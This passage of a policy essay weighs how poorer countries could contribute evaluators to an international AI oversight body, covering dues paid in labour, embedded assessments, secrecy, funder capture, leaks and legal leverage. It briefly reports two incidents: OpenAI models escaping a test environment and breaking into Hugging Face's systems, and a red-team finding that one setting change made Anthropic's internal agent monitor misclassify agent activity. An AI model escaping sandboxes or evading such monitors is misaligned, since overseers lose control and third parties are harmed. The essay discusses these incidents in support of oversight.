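The smaller minimum would raise the country's associate fee by about 60 per cent, which it could probably afford. The larger one would make associate status twice as expensive as full membership. Kenya, whose share would be nearer 0.1 per cent, would lose most of its discount even with the smaller minimum. A body that wants poorer members should therefore have no minimum, or a token one like the test-ban organisation's. It also has little reason to copy the rule that associates have no vote, because a country can contribute its full share as work.

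#### Paying with people

The country sends the body twenty evaluators, each valued at $200,000 a year, so their work is worth $4 million. Under the rule that CERN used for India, half of this counts as the country's contribution and the body pays the other half into a fund for the country's costs. The country gets $2 million in credit and $2 million in money for agreed purposes. Its net cost is

*N* = *n*(*c* − *v*/2)

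where *n* is the number of evaluators, *c* is what each one actually costs the country, and *v* is the agreed value. If each costs $120,000, the country spends a net $400,000, which is less than its full share in cash. The two ways of paying cost the same at $125,000 per evaluator. Someone who has to live in London or San Francisco could easily cost more than that, so the country does best when its people can work at home.

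Five evaluators would earn enough credit to cover the country's $500,000 in dues. The other fifteen would earn $1.5 million in credit it could not use itself. It could offer this credit to its neighbours, but $1.5 million would cover the full shares of fifteen countries with Kenya's income, and a government that pays for fifteen memberships may expect those countries to vote with it. It would be safer to ban such transfers and pay the full $200,000 for each evaluator beyond the first five.

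The body can afford to let many members pay dues in labour. Every $2 of labour saves $2 in salaries, which covers the $1 of dues it cancels and the $1 it costs for the fund. But labour can replace at most the $40 million staff budget, which would cover $20 million in dues. Members would have to pay the other four-fifths in cash, because the body can't buy chips or hire guards with labour credits. ITER had trouble collecting cash even from rich members.

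#### Tasks, a twin, raw results and a vote

| People | Task | Where | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Write and score tests of fraud and other misuse in local languages | At home | Every team that tests models in those languages |
| 6 | Read logs of harmless agent tests, separately from a second country's team | At home | The board that accepts results |
| 4 | Re-run randomly chosen segments of training | A sealed cluster | Inspectors checking a developer's declaration |
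| 2 | Join assessment teams inside developers | Developers' offices | The whole membership |

The country would keep its test questions secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have reason to protect their own material as well as the developer's, because a test loses its value once a model has trained on the questions. Secrecy also makes the country harder to replace, since another government could hire speakers of the language but would need months to write and try out equally good questions.

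The body could agree not to publish a verdict on a model until the language results are in or three weeks have passed. Other members would then have to wait for the work, but a country could not block a report by doing nothing.

The country's institute would have a ten-year partnership with an established one, such as Singapore's, and the two would exchange staff. The $600,000 a year for each pair of institutes would pay mainly for posts at home, which DARA's trainees lacked for years. India's one-year postings to CERN meant constant retraining, so postings of two or three years would be better.

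Members would receive prompts, answers and logs along with the scores, just as members of the test-ban treaty receive raw recordings. They would use a secure room to read anything that could help an attacker. The country would also have one vote on a methods board, which would choose the tests, set the pass marks and decide when a result is good enough to publish. India's engineers had no such vote at CERN, although their evidence changed its rules for testing magnets.

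### Developers already own their machines

CERN sought outside help with the LHC because its construction budget fell short. A frontier developer has no such shortfall, so it may not want the twenty evaluators a country offers.

Developers do seem to want some outsiders involved, because the public has little reason to believe a developer's own safety claims. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

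These embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, can find problems that tests from outside would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one, which took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made it much less likely to monitor them.

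Few organisations can do this work, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so trained people from more countries would be useful. But Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and it could find enough of them in rich countries. The members can make their teams worth inviting by offering languages, local knowledge and more staff, but they can't force a company to invite them.

### Secret weights and private property

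CERN publishes its results, but a developer's weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars to its competitors.

Inspectors can often do their work without seeing secrets, as they do at Brazil's enrichment plant. For AI, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running a model on hardware that keeps its weights encrypted. Evaluators would get selected measurements of the model's internal activity through a standard interface, and a further check would limit what they could take away. If such hardware works as intended, evaluators could look for hidden abilities without being able to copy the model.

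Sharing the findings is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

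Thirty governments with access to the unredacted version would worry Anthropic more than METR does, especially if some of them support rival developers. The members could reduce the conflict by separating two kinds of evidence. Every member could see the answers to questions that the members wrote, since these reveal fairly little about how the developer trained the model. Records of the training methods would stay at the company, where a small mixed team would read them and report to the other members. Most members would therefore have to trust the team's account of those records.

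Ownership is a deeper problem than secrecy. Universities in ATLAS supplied parts of the detector and maintain them, but no country owns part of Anthropic's training run. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that let a developer withdraw from an assessment before anyone publishes the findings.

Officials routinely inspect banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories that belong to private companies. Their right to enter comes from law, not from the owners' membership in an organization. The members of an AI body could own the tools for oversight, including the test questions, the trusted cluster and a register of chips, but they would still need somebody else's permission to use them on a training run.

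### Models change faster than training programmes

A PhD takes at least three years, and in that time a frontier developer may release a dozen models. When the Network's members published their full report on ten languages in 2026, both models they had tested were about two years old.

Much of what evaluators learn, such as how to design a fair test or how fraudsters in Manila operate, is still useful for testing the next model. An AI institute could train people on the job, as CERN did with India's engineers. They could start with open-weight models and move on to closed ones when the institute gets access.

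A slow assessment is more dangerous than a slow degree. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The alternative is a rushed investigation after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, then had six days at OpenAI to investigate. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

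Six more people reading logs would have helped in a case like that, if they already had clearance and knew the systems. Membership can provide standing teams of such people but can't force a developer to admit them early enough.

### Evaluators who depend on a funder

In the illustration, the country gets $2 million a year from the body for its evaluators and $600,000 for its institute. If one rich member pays a quarter of the body's budget, the country may hesitate to criticise that member's companies. The country's own government could also pressure the evaluators, for instance while it is trying to attract a developer's data centre.

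The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses a similar danger, that evaluators will depend on developers. It says that frontier AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the evaluating organisations, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also calls for several evaluating organisations to work inside each developer, and for evaluators to be free to say where they disagree.

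An international body could add some rules of its own:

- No member pays more than a fifth of the budget.
- Funding for each institute is fixed for five years, whatever its evaluators find.
- The body assigns evaluators to developers by lot, but never to a company that is investing in their country.
- Two countries' teams examine important questions separately, and the body publishes both answers.

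These rules would make the body harder to capture, because a company or government would have to influence several teams without knowing which ones. They would not protect it if its largest funders left at the same time. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier than voluntary contributions if the companies had no say in who spent it, but only governments can impose one.

### More sites, more leaks

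Fourteen of the country's twenty evaluators would never handle a closed model's weights, so their offices add little to the risk of theft. The other six would work at the developer's offices, where the weights already are. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can be safer than remote testing, which often exposes passwords and other credentials to the internet. The developer can provide the computers, log what visitors do and check what they take away.

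Security checks also can't stop visitors from leaving with what they have learned. One remedy is a cooling-off period before an evaluator may work for a competitor. Some American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with a strict enough rule, an evaluator may pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival at once.

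Spying by governments is harder to prevent, and a body with open membership should expect some. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and AI developers' home governments would certainly insist on the same right. If they refused every applicant from a country, that country would lose its place in the most sensitive work without any vote. The members could agree that a host government may reject individuals but not everyone of a given nationality, and that after a refusal it must accept at least one of the country's next three candidates. A powerful host might still break that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

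### What could make developers and governments grant access

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves."

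Companies may not fully keep such promises. OpenAI's chief executive had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but judged that the terms fell short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings hardly affect decisions.

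#### Law and market access

The European Union has the strongest legal powers that any government outside the developers' home countries has used so far. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Companies based elsewhere must comply if they supply the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, six times the illustrative body's budget. A Commission spokesman also said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

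Even with these powers, the EU has not been well informed. It waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

One reason may be a lack of staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Twenty seconded evaluators would enlarge it by more than half. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the Commission might be able to use evaluators from poorer countries without a new treaty. This is probably the quickest way for those countries to get access to a closed model,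 although the Commission would decide what their evaluators saw.

The country's market is too small to give it the same power. If sales are proportional to national income, a developer shut out of that market would lose about 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Twenty such countries with a common rule could threaten a tenth of its revenue. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China individually but can keep some choice by acting together. Carrying out the threat would also harm the countries, though, because their hospitals and businesses would lose access to the model.

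#### Procurement and data centres

A government can set conditions as a customer without passing a new law for the whole market. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law, including procurement rules, already provides a mandate and a framework for continuing evaluation of AI. Twenty governments could put the same clause in their contracts and buy only models that the shared body had tested. Such a clause works best for the product the government is buying, because few developers would open a whole training run to win a small contract.

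Hosting data centres gives a country more direct leverage. The host government grants the land and building permits and often controls the electricity supply, so it could require a developer to allow power readings and visits by inspectors. Most less-resourced countries lack this leverage because they have no data centre suited to advanced AI. Many sites also run finished models for customers instead of training new ones. A country that set strict conditions alone might lose the investment to a neighbour, so a group of hosts would have to agree on the same conditions.

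Countries could also gain leverage by controlling something that developers need for their supply chain. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) considers this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future, but notes that some countries are mainly exposed to AI's effects and have no strong position in the supply chain. Those countries would need allies that have one, such as the makers of chips or chipmaking equipment.

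#### The developers' home governments

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks earlier, as Winter-Levy recounts, the company had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. In July it was also deciding which organisations could use some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models, according to sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House, however, called participation voluntary.

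A contract with a developer is therefore worth little if the developer's government objects. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported the White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers. The justification was "because they're American companies", and any international body would have to overcome that argument.

The US government can impose duties on AI developers. Its AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the government opposes international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports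 it.

The US government might accept foreign inspectors in exchange for inspections of Chinese developers. A team from several countries that neither government considers a rival could then inspect developers in both the United States and China. So far, neither government has shown that it wants such an exchange.

### What members can settle and what needs law

| Difficulty | What members can settle among themselves | What needs legal power |
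|---|---|---|
| Developers don't need partners | Offer languages, local knowledge and trained staff | A duty to admit the body's evaluators |
| Weights and methods are secret | Decide who reads which evidence, and where | Access to evidence that a developer wants to withhold |
| The training run is private | Own the tests, the trusted cluster and the chip register | Entry to data centres, and a right to finish an assessment |
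| Models change quickly | Fund lasting posts, twins and standing teams | Access before release |
| Funders can capture evaluators | Cap contributions and assign teams by lot | A compulsory levy on developers |
| More people may leak more | Vet staff, use few sites and require cooling-off periods | Penalties for theft, and a limit on the host's right to refuse inspectors |

The middle column contains most of what CERN, DARA and the test-ban organisation have already worked out, and a group of willing countries could start on it with open-weight models. The right-hand column depends mainly on a few governments. The EU can set conditions for models that companies offer in Europe, but it has far less power over a model that an American developer trains in the United States and uses only for its own research. The United States would have to pass the law needed for that model.
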